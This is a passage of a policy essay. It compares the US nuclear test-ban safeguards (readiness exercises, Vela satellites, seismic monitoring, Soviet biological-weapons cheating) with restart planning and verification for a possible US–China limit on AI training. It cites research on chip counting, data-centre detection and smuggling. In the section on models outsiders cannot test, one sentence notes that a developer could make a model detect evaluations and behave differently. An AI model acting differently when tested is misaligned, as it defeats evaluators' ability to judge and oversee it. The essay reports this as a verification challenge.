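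Between exercises, the crews flew scientific missions. In 1966 a flying laboratory followed the moon's shadow off Brazil at 600 miles an hour, so that astronomers could watch a total eclipse for three minutes instead of less than two. The next year, one aircraft flew to Alaska and another to New Zealand to observe the northern and southern lights at the same moment. The flights produced real research and trained the crews to put delicate instruments in the right place at the right second. Ogle's colleagues recommend this sort of related work.

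The programme also had a target that anyone could check. By 1965 it could begin dropping bombs, and launching some missiles, within two months of an order, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970). A national plan of October 1968 listed tests for months two to twenty-four. By then the planners cared more about high-altitude explosions, which would show how missile-defence warheads performed, than about dropping bombs from aircraft.

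The total cost of staying ready to resume testing is difficult to calculate. Kennedy had set aside $22 million to prepare Johnston Island, and the standing task force had only 159 authorized posts in June 1965, but money for the aircraft, ships and exercises came from many budgets. That made the programme easy to cut, since each agency could reduce its own spending without considering the effect on the whole programme.

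### How the readiness programme ended

The AEC and the Defense Department jointly made the first deep cut in October 1969, for technical and budgetary reasons. They ended the joint exercises, halved contractor support, stopped maintaining the stock of sampling rockets and decided to develop new instruments only as far as prototypes. They accepted that the first tests would now take five or six months to begin, and the high-altitude tests 12 to 14 months.

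Within a year the Atomic Energy Commission had disposed of its construction machinery on Johnston Atoll and in Hawaii, along with vehicles and workshop tools it had no current use for. It lent buildings to other agencies, including the Post Office, but kept the right to take them back. The commission acknowledged that if it were ordered to resume testing, it would have to buy or borrow most of the equipment it needed.

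These savings were reasonable, because designers could answer more and more of their questions with underground tests. But the agencies would also need longer to resume the banned tests, and few people outside them would notice. The Joint Chiefs had asked for the ability to test "promptly" without saying how many weeks that meant, so the agencies didn't break the promise when two months became six or fourteen.

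The Air Force then withdrew its support, and Sandia and Ogle's colleagues both say the programme effectively ended in 1975. In January 1976 President Ford changed the promise to match, replacing prompt resumption with a "basic capability." In July 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the period from mid-1975 to September 1976 and rated support for the readiness safeguard adequate. They gave lower ratings to underground testing and the laboratories, which had far more money but also more demanding promises to meet.

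Some of the facilities remained. In 1984 the Energy and Defense Departments agreed to keep Johnston Atoll in case the country needed it for atmospheric tests. In 1993 Congress forbade spending on the capability to conduct such tests, and the legislators who drafted the final text agreed that the United States no longer needed it.

The Soviet Union never made the sudden break that the Chiefs had feared. Supporters of readiness can say that the rehearsals deterred one, but the treaty also held for decades after the rehearsals stopped. Readiness may have mattered most in the early years, when each side trusted the other least, though the history can't settle this. It suggests that a readiness programme lasts about as long as people can imagine using it, which in this case was roughly ten years.

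### Readiness for underground tests in Nevada

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon underground in September 1992, and since then it has also had to consider how quickly it could resume underground tests. For most of that time, officials have said they could conduct one two to three years after an order. In 2003 Congress told the Energy Department to shorten that to 18 months by October 2006, but it then cut the funding and the goal lapsed.

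In 2017 the NNSA replaced the single estimate with three:

- 6 to 10 months for a simple test, if the government waived some of the usual rules;
- 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented test of an existing weapon;
- 60 months for a test to develop a new capability.

The test of 15 September 1961 was simple and quick but had almost no scientific value. A president who wants to send a message can have a test like that fairly soon, but finding out whether a warhead works takes longer because it requires a shaft, instruments and people who can interpret the results.

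Nobody has checked these estimates in practice. In 2009 Barry Hannah, who had overseen the W76 refit, suggested to the Congressional Research Service that a crew rehearse a test each year by preparing a shaft, building instruments and a dummy device, lowering them into the ground and sealing the hole. Hannah said that the country was losing many of the lessons of its test programme, and that an exercise would preserve some of them and help identify which equipment was worth keeping. He added that if the country ever had to test, it would probably have to do so quickly.

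The same report suggested that the directors of the laboratories and the Nevada site should testify to Congress every year on whether they could still carry out a test, and that Congress should also hear from people who disagreed with them. Testimony would be cheaper than an exercise but less convincing, because the directors could honestly say they believed in a plan that would fail, as the managers of the Fogbank project presumably would have.

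### The order of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, President Trump ordered nuclear tests to resume and said the process would begin immediately. By the NNSA's estimate, even a simple explosion was at least six months away. Three days after the order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion involved no nuclear explosions, only trials of the other parts of a weapon. Trump meanwhile insisted that Russia and China were testing in secret.

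On 5 November, before Washington had cleared up the confusion, President Vladimir Putin told his officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for Russian nuclear tests. His defence minister had recommended starting preparations at once at the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. In February 2026 the US State Department accused China of carrying out a small secret nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denied.

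The American moratorium on nuclear testing was still in force in July 2026. The 2027 budget request had no line for nuclear tests, so the time needed to resume them is unlikely to have fallen below the 2017 estimates.

A few words from a president therefore prompted Russia to start planning, but did nothing to make the United States readier. A government that talks about resuming without having prepared gives its rivals a reason to prepare while remaining unready itself. In the 1960s, by contrast, the United States prepared openly for years under its readiness programme, while continuing to say that it meant to observe the treaty.

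### What restarting AI training would need

Suppose the United States and China had limited training compute, and the United States then found China cheating or the agreement simply ended. To train large models again it would need chips, electricity, data, skilled staff, legal authority and a plan that people had practised. These would not fade at the same rate:

| What a restart needs | How it would decay | What might preserve it |
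|---|---|---|
| Chips with fast links between them | Slowly, if companies use them for permitted work; at once, if the agreement removes the links | Storing the links under seal, with a tested procedure for reinstalling them |
| Electricity | Fairly quickly, as other customers take it | Contracts that let the operator reclaim it within a set time |
| Data and code | Slowly, though licences expire and old code may not run on new chips | The yearly trial of the archive |
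| Staff | Within months, as teams break up | A few teams on retainer |
| Legal authority | Hardly at all, but it may never have existed | A law that says who can order a restart and on what evidence |
| A rehearsed plan | Within a year or two, as people and machines change | A yearly exercise |

The machines should be the easier part to keep ready. The test equipment on Johnston Atoll earned nothing in storage, whereas companies would go on using their data centres to run existing models for customers. But the customers would come to depend on those models. A government that diverted a large part of the country's AI chips to an emergency training run would have to switch off services that hospitals, banks and perhaps the armed forces were using. It should decide in advance which services to switch off first.

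Teams would probably decline fastest, as the Pacific task force did after 1958. A new team could use existing AI models to replace some of what the engineers knew, but not to gain the authority to make decisions or find out which power company to call.

Legal authority is the requirement planners are most likely to forget. In 1962 the United States had bombs and aircraft but no convenient place to test the bombs until Kennedy reached a deal with the British. If the government wanted to restart AI work that an agreement had forbidden, the equipment would belong to private companies. The government would need either the power to commandeer it or a contract allowing its use, and a company that doubted the evidence of cheating might go to court. It would be better to settle these legal questions before an emergency.

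Most of the preparations can go on at the same time. Restart time is therefore not the sum of all the delays but roughly

restart time = longest preparation + training + safety testing.

Suppose reclaiming the electricity takes six months, reassembling the staff three and obtaining legal authority one, and all three start at once. Training then takes ten weeks and safety testing a month, so the whole restart takes a little over nine months. Halving the time to reclaim the electricity would save three months. Reassembling the staff faster would save nothing, because training would still have to wait for the electricity. These numbers are only illustrative, but a government that worked out the real ones would know which delays to spend money on reducing.

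The training itself might be quick. Sixteen H100 chips can perform about 10²² operations in a week, so 16,000 of them would need ten weeks for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

A single estimate of restart time would still be too crude, because the time depends on the task. Following the NNSA's example, planners could give one estimate for repeating an old training run from the archive, a longer one for building a new model with full safety testing, and a third for matching whatever a cheating rival had built. Officials would then be less tempted to promise a restart time too short for the work they end up needing.

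The estimate for safety testing deserves particular suspicion. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American designers certified some weapons without testing them. Robert Thorn, then deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that some of these worked when the laboratory later tested them and others did not. He blamed pressure and too much faith in theory. A company restarting after a long limit would be in a similar position, because it would be using methods it had tried only on small models. It would also be in a race, when people are most inclined to skip safety testing.

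### Whether readiness looks like a planned breakout

To a rival, preparations for a quick restart may look like plans for breakout, the arms control term for breaking an agreement at a convenient moment. Both would use the same teams, chips and orders. If each side fears that the other could break out first, each may keep shortening its restart time until the agreement no longer protects either of them.

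In 1961 American officials worried, with some reason, about seeming to have prepared for nuclear tests. When Moscow announced that it would resume testing, it said it was an open secret that the United States was on the threshold of underground tests and was only waiting for a pretext. A few days later Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued against a hurried first explosion, partly because it would seem to confirm the Soviet claim that the Americans had been preparing all along.

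But the Americans had held back their drilling and cable orders for fear of such accusations, and Moscow made the accusations anyway. Norman Ramsey, a physicist advising the AEC, had argued in July that the United States should drill holes and even consider putting devices in them. He thought a leak would not harm the negotiations, because it would only show that the country was serious. He may have been too confident, but holding back delayed the laboratories by weeks or months and won little goodwill.

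The exercises of 1964 to 1968 are stronger evidence that a treaty can survive open preparations. Hundreds of Americans went to the Pacific every year to practise for the nuclear tests the treaty forbade, and the Soviet Union did not withdraw. But waiting carried little risk for the Soviet Union, because an actual explosion would have been unmistakable and one more series of American tests would not have overturned the military balance.

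An AI rehearsal would be harder to tell from a violation. At the rate given above, 16,000 H100 chips working together would perform 10²² operations in ten minutes, and a run of that size would need approval from inspectors under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The chips would reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ in about 17 hours. A crew could learn a good deal in that time about whether the machines still worked together, but leaving them running any longer would break the agreement.

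Each side could make this less alarming by announcing its exercises, inviting inspectors and agreeing that the machines would stop automatically at a set number of operations. Planners could also practise most of the procedure without training a model, by tracing who signs which order and timing how long an operator needs to reclaim its power. Hannah's exercise for Nevada used a dummy device for a similar reason.

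A government could also choose to take longer to resume. The 1965 programme aimed to be ready to resume testing in two months and the 1970 programme in five to fourteen, and the longer times would have alarmed a rival less. If the United States kept its teams and archive but left the fast links between chips under seal, it could still restart within months, while Chinese inspectors would see the broken seals well before any large model was finished. This works only if China accepts a similar arrangement, since neither side would want to be much slower than the other.

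Even a restart plan that complies with the agreement has a drawback, because an agreement impresses other countries less when both sides are visibly preparing to leave it. The Joint Chiefs used this argument in 1978, when President Jimmy Carter's government was considering a full test ban of three to five years. In June they said that a programme assuring the resumption of tests afterwards could partly offset the risks. In September they questioned how a ban with an announced option to resume would persuade other countries to give up nuclear weapons. Their motives were hardly neutral, since they were now counting against the ban an option they had asked for themselves, but the tension they identified was real.

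### Whether a pause makes the later jump larger

A limit on training large models might also create a danger when it ends. If companies keep buying chips while the limit is in force, they will be able to train a much larger model once it is lifted. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the idea to argue for developing advanced AI sooner, because less spare computing power would have built up and progress would be more gradual.

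The size of the jump depends on two kinds of growth. Suppose the stock of chips multiplies by *h* each year and better algorithms multiply what each operation achieves by *e*. After a pause of *t* years, the largest possible run would be worth (*h* × *e*)ᵗ times the largest run before it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that puts *e* at about 3. If the stock of chips merely doubled every year, a three-year pause would end as follows:

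| During the pause | Size of the possible jump after three years |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms both improve | 216 times |
| Only algorithms improve | 27 times |
| Only the stock of chips grows | 8 times |
| Neither improves | None |

On these assumptions, freezing the number of chips would solve only part of the problem. Research on algorithms would matter more, which is another reason to be careful about the work a limit still allows.

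Defenders of a pause reply that the world would have reached the same point without one, and possibly gone further, since companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. They are right that the pause doesn't create the 216-fold increase, but it does remove the intermediate steps. Without a pause, people would have encountered a series of somewhat stronger models and had a chance to find out what went wrong with each.

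Nuclear weapons laboratories kept designing during the test moratorium, and by May 1961 Los Alamos had five devices ready to detonate. When the moratorium ended, the United States and the Soviet Union tested at a pace they never reached again. They learned less than the number of explosions might suggest. Shortly before the Soviet Union resumed testing, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, and his colleague Carson Mark had expected new tests to yield perhaps twice the force per pound from the larger weapons. A backlog of AI research might produce larger gains.

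The best remedy is to end the limit in stages. If governments allowed at most a threefold increase at each step, five steps would cover the whole 216-fold increase. At one step every six months, this would take about two and a half years and let testers examine each generation of models before the next.

That schedule suits a limit that ends by agreement, but is of little use to a government that has just caught its rival cheating and fears it is months behind. That government would be tempted to use every available chip, including those saved up during the pause, and so make the largest possible jump at the worst time. The law that authorizes a restart could reduce this danger by limiting the first training run to the scale the rival is believed to have reached. If intelligence agencies believed that China had trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, the United States could match that and then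 stop to test the result. The limit would be hard to enforce on a frightened government, and it would require fairly accurate knowledge of what China had done.

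## Monitoring the other side

A plan for resuming banned work is little use to a government that doesn't know its rival has cheated. The Joint Chiefs' fourth safeguard was a promise to get better at detecting violations. The United States largely kept that promise for nuclear tests, and by the end of the century even small explosions were hard to hide. But when the Soviet Union broke a treaty banning biological weapons on an enormous scale, outsiders had no clear proof for about 15 years. Large AI training runs are harder to hide than much of the research behind them, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity, while the research often needs only a few chips in an ordinary office.

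### How the United States watched for nuclear tests

The United States already had part of a detection system when the Chiefs asked for a better one. On 3 September 1949, an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, five days after the explosion. The unit responsible, now called the Air Force Technical Applications Center, went on to operate seismometers, underwater microphones and sampling aircraft around the world. In 1959 the Pentagon's research agency started Project Vela to find ways to detect tests in space and underground. The safeguard put a presidential promise behind work that was already under way.

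The first two Vela satellites went into orbit on 17 October 1963, a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force. From more than 60,000 miles up, they could detect the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from a nuclear explosion in space. Later models could also detect the double flash from an explosion in the atmosphere. The United States had launched 12 Vela satellites by 1970. They also picked up previously unknown bursts of gamma rays from far outside the solar system.

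Underground explosions were harder to monitor, and Vela money transformed seismology. It equipped about 120 stations in some 60 countries with identical instruments so researchers could compare their records. It also paid for an array of 525 seismometers in Montana. Much of the data was open, which is one reason scientists outside the government could later challenge official claims about the need for inspectors.

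In 1958 the experts at Geneva hoped to detect most underground explosions down to five kilotons. In 2002 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences judged that the international network for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty could reliably detect explosions of about 0.1 kilotons, one-fiftieth the size, in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa. The panel thought a skilled cheater might still be able to hide an explosion of a kiloton or two. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than 20 of the network's stations recorded the explosion, which was smaller than a kiloton.

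Even good instruments left some disputes unresolved. On 22 September 1979 an ageing Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts and weapons scientists thought it was. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a small secret explosion more than five years earlier, in June 2020. American officials may have had their evidence much sooner, but detection time, the time between the start of a violation and the other side having good evidence of it, can be long when the violation is small.

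Monitoring also deteriorates without steady funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, an open network of 152 seismic stations relied mainly on two types of seismometer. By 2009 one type had been out of production for ten years, and the other was failing three times as often as before. Low and erratic funding had disrupted the training of graduate students, and agencies were struggling to replace retiring seismologists.

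### Why one safeguard became two

The 1963 safeguard covered both checking compliance with the treaty and keeping up with "Sino-Soviet" nuclear work in general. In 1990 the Senate split these into separate safeguards.

By 1990, treaty monitoring had its own rules. The two treaties then before the Senate let each side measure some of the other's explosions on site, and the new safeguard tied its research to that verification. Seismologists and the Air Force only had to determine whether an explosion had taken place and how large it was, which they could do.

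The second safeguard, on general intelligence, covered nuclear arsenals and weapons programmes worldwide, including those of countries that had signed no treaty. It needed spies and analysts more than seismometers. As long as one sentence covered both test detection and general intelligence, a government could cite its excellent seismometers while its knowledge of foreign weapons programmes declined.

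### Soviet cheating on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it provides no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that secretly developed biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American officials raised suspicions in 1980, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible.

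The best evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes. He fled to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

The United States had excellent satellites throughout this period, but a photograph of a plant that grows bacteria doesn't show whether it makes vaccines or weapons. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, shakes the ground. More money for monitoring would probably have helped less against Biopreparat than it did against nuclear tests, because there was no equivalent signal for better instruments to detect. The value of a promise to improve monitoring therefore depends on how much evidence a violation leaves.

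### Counting a rival's chips

For AI, the most useful physical evidence is the specialized chips. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the United States can learn a lot from sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

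Smuggling is the main reason to distrust the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. That is about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch guessed that journalists and prosecutors had found between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, with a middle value of about 25 per cent.

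The uncertainty is as important as the total. Epoch's estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier estimate from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. These ranges are too wide to be much help to an analyst who has to say whether China could be hiding a cluster of 100,000 chips.

It is also hard to say how quickly officials notice smuggling. The United States banned sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and by 2024 reporters had found widespread evidence that they were being smuggled in. In the largest case so far, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch notes a long gap between the government's hold on shipments to the front company and the public charges, so the government evidently knew before the public did. *U.S. secretly tracked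 AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reports that officials have also covertly followed shipments to see if they ended up in China.

But sales records provide little information about chips China makes for itself, and Epoch's estimate leaves out chips Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. To monitor rentals, the United States would need to know who the customers are and how much computing they use.

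### Finding the data centres

A government that knows how many chips its rival has must still find out where they are. Large data centres are fairly easy to spot because they need power lines and cooling equipment. In 2025 two American organizations, Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, mapped 207 AI data centres in China (The Washington Times, 2025).

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a single test, in which a computer program examining satellite pictures recognized every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Large data centres are recognizable by their cooling equipment. A small building with a row of large cooling towers looks odd, whereas the equipment for a one-megawatt data centre looks much like that of a hospital or hotel.

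The implications for a limit depend on how long a facility of each size would need to break it. The table combines these findings with the rate used earlier, at which 16 H100 chips perform about 10²² operations in a week. The power figure for the largest facility comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders would notice if nobody hid it | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
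|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A very large and conspicuous site | 3 hours | 11 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 27 hours | 16 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little that stands out | 11 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing | 16 weeks | 31 years |

Satellites could not enforce the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, because a hundred chips could exceed it in four months. At 10²⁶, a cheater would need about 6,000 chips to finish within half a year, which is close to the size that analysts can find. A higher ceiling is easier to monitor but allows more capable models. Scher and colleagues accept the harder monitoring and rely on inspectors and control of the chip supply, so satellites would be used only to find sites that a government had failed to declare.

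An outside government would have fairly good warning of a big site, because construction takes months at least and the building is visible before the first chip runs. Power records could help confirm what the site is for, since a data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so does a cryptocurrency mine. The government would also need the local utility to hand over its records, which China is unlikely to allow without an agreement.

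Deliberate concealment makes monitoring harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also caution that intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers do. Cheating gets easier as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building would hold about ten times as much computing power after five years.

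Others are far more confident. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a verified US–China deal called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the same plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

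Epoch's catalogue of large sites covers a much smaller share, only 15 per cent of the world's chips, because Epoch used public sources and deliberately looked only for the biggest sites. The AI Futures Project assumes that the governments can examine the manufacturers' customer records, and presumably that they want to find everything. Its 98.5 per cent is therefore an estimate of what two governments could do together, and the United States could do much less alone.

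Even 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. A reader discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. Rodriguez and Cox argue that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This is reasonable if the open projects are still advancing, as they would be under Plan A. Under a strict ceiling, the open projects would stop advancing, and the secret project could catch up much more easily.

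### Models that outsiders cannot test

Published models are the easiest part of a rival's programme to study. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it within days. Such tests suggest that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about three to seven months, according to estimates in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

But a developer chooses which models to publish. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026, it voluntarily announced that the model existed and what it could do. *China's Mythos Moment*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes three ways China might handle such a model. In one of them, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. Mike Kuiken, a member of a US congressional commission on China, said in 2025 that Americans should always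 assume China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025).

That advice is prudent for a military planner but a poor basis for judging compliance. If the United States treats the absence of evidence as a sign of a hidden model, no amount of restraint by China could satisfy it. Beijing has the same difficulty with American companies, which also use models internally before release.

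*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why tests of public models miss so much. A state could use a model for hacking, disinformation or further AI research without releasing it. A dishonest developer might also detect tests of a public model and make it behave differently. The tests show how a model responds, but not how much computing or what training went into it.

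In satellite images, a data centre looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Without access to the machines, an outside government would probably learn about an internal model through a leak or through the model's effects, such as an unexplained improvement in a rival's cyberattacks, perhaps months after the model was built.

An agreement could reveal more about the other side's unpublished models by requiring developers to declare internal models above a certain size and let inspectors test them. Unilateral safeguards can't do this, but a government can report its estimates of published and unpublished models separately, so that readers don't mistake a gap of a few months in published models for a measure of the whole programme.

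### People who might talk

Research is even harder to monitor than models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers must eventually use more chips, but a secret project might not do so until late.

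Researchers are easier to follow than experiments, because few people can do this work. Scher thinks tens of thousands worldwide is a reasonable estimate. An intelligence agency could notice when leading researchers stop publishing, change employers or disappear from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would reveal less in AI, because companies already keep much of their best work secret.

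Defectors and whistleblowers can reveal things that photographs don't show. Scher suggests anonymous channels, large rewards and asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family. One model is the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

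A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if it has many members. Suppose each member has a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing it in any year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is 63 per cent a year for 500 people and about 10 per cent for 50.

Biopreparat suggests that the real chance can be far lower. Although its workforce was huge, the decisive defector took about 15 years to appear. Most employees saw only a small part of the work, and the Soviet Union punished disclosure severely and made it difficult to leave. Chinese researchers travel and correspond much more freely than Soviet ones did, but a government running a secret project would presumably restrict the people in it.

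AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a project, which could need a few dozen trusted staff instead of hundreds if AI systems do most of the research. Scher points out that automation helps inspectors in one way, because close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer objections than close monitoring of people. But that helps only where inspectors have access. A government watching from outside loses potential informants without gaining another source of information.

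### Whether anyone can verify a limit on AI

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, believe the whole effort is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they write that one model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins, all in the same day, with "no inspectable change in inventory." Countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg consider none of these "amenable to inspections or ceilings."

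Their political argument is separate. They think China wants AI agreements because American courts would enforce them against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. China is also behind, so it gains from anything that slows everyone down. They recommend denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and moving as fast as possible.

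They are largely right about the inspection of uses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, both immediately and after five years of serious effort. It rated the verifiability of detailed rules on AI weapons as "very limited" immediately and only "limited" after five years. Neither government could therefore easily tell whether the other was keeping to the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions.

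But a limit on training restricts how much computing goes into a model, not what people later do with it, so the example of the legal brief and the fraudulent email doesn't apply. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

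Dodge and Hochberg rely on the same facts. Their alternative to arms control is export control, which works only if the United States can count chips and keep track of where they go. It is hard to see why this would be possible for export controls but not for a treaty, and any smuggling that made it impossible under a treaty would also undermine export controls.

The cases of diversion are nevertheless the best part of Dodge and Hochberg's argument. Singapore charged three men over servers whose destination they had allegedly misrepresented. Reporters found 11 Chinese organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests that the problem is larger than these examples show. Dodge and Hochberg reply, in effect, that the United States should police the routes better, and a supporter of a treaty could say the same. A treaty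 could also oblige the Chinese government to stop the trade in smuggled American chips, which is legal inside China, though Dodge and Hochberg would answer that the government wouldn't comply.

The verification studies are also less reassuring than they first seem. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not verify rules on data centre computing in 2025, and could do so only after five years of serious effort. They think outside monitoring can reveal the broad shape of a rival's programme, such as its investment in chips and power, but not the details of its computations. Both sides would have to accept monitoring equipment to check those details. Devices attached to the network cables between chips might take as little as several months of focused work to develop and install, while new features built into the chips would take years.

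Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Combining several weak methods can make detection more likely. If three each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation within a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. This assumes they fail independently, but a careful government would try to defeat them all at once. Only the methods that depend on people are nearly ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

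Dodge and Hochberg also claim that company secrets make effective verification impossible. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let governments and companies prove compliance without revealing their secrets. In one design, a data centre produces a short code that commits its owner to a record of what the machines did. Both sides then build and guard a neutral data centre, which checks the full record and reports only whether it breaks the rules. The claim of impossibility is therefore too strong, but the tools can't be called ready either, because nobody has yet done this between rival governments.

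The technical studies can't settle the political argument, and they mostly don't address it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out sovereignty, law and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Harack and colleagues say their optimism depends on political will. A secret American project would also have to survive a free press, Congress and the courts, constraints that a Chinese one would largely escape. But Dodge and Hochberg's historical evidence is partly about enforcement rather than monitoring. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, which better monitoring would not have changed.

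On balance, they are right about what the United States could verify in late 2026, but wrong to attribute the limits on verification to the nature of AI. A government could not responsibly sign a strict limit on training if it had only its own satellites and spies to check compliance. It could sign one that let inspectors into declared data centres and used satellites and spies to look for undeclared ones, if China agreed and both sides had spent several years preparing.

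### What an AI monitoring safeguard should promise

The Senate's 1990 division of monitoring into two safeguards would suit AI well. One would cover compliance with any agreement between the United States and China. The other would cover China's AI programme as a whole, including internal models, chip production and research that the agreement doesn't mention. The United States needs the second safeguard even if it agrees to nothing stricter than the dialogue and incident channel it already has.

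The compliance safeguard should state the smallest violation it aims to detect and how soon it aims to detect it. The Chiefs asked only for whatever improvement was practical. A government could meet that standard and still fall further behind as the technology changed. For a limit on AI training, the target might be to detect a hidden facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents within six months. The agencies would have to recalculate that size every year as chips and training methods improved.

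Detection time matters because it adds to restart time. If it takes a year to detect a secret project and another nine months to restart, train and test a comparable model, the cheater has 21 months before the other side can match it. Spending that cuts detection time by six months is worth as much as spending that cuts restart time by the same amount, and it is less likely to look like preparation for a breakout.

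Officials could measure detection time by testing their methods on American data centres. One team would choose centres of different sizes, including a few that had never appeared in public databases. Another would try to find them using only the kinds of images and trade records it could obtain about China. The share it found and the time it took would be much better evidence than an agency's assurance that its methods work. The results would probably overstate the agencies' abilities slightly, since the owners of those data centres would not be trying to hide them.

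The United States also needs evidence it can show to others. In the debate over the nuclear test ban, the Congressional Research Service suggested sharing unclassified detection methods with the international monitoring organization, because other countries might trust the organization's data more than American data and the United States could keep its own sources secret. Commercial satellite images and public chip databases could do the same for AI. An accusation that rests entirely on a secret informant would be hard to prove to allies, and a president who could not persuade them might hesitate to act on it.

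## Making the safeguards binding, funded and open to checking

A government that promises to keep its laboratories strong and watch its rival closely must fund both every year, long after the officials who made the promise have left. American presidents and senators have put such promises in several legal forms, from a letter to a condition of ratification. The safeguards that lasted mostly had an ordinary law or a budget of their own. AI safeguards could have the same support, even though no AI pledge between the United States and China has gone to the Senate.

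### From a letter to a binding condition

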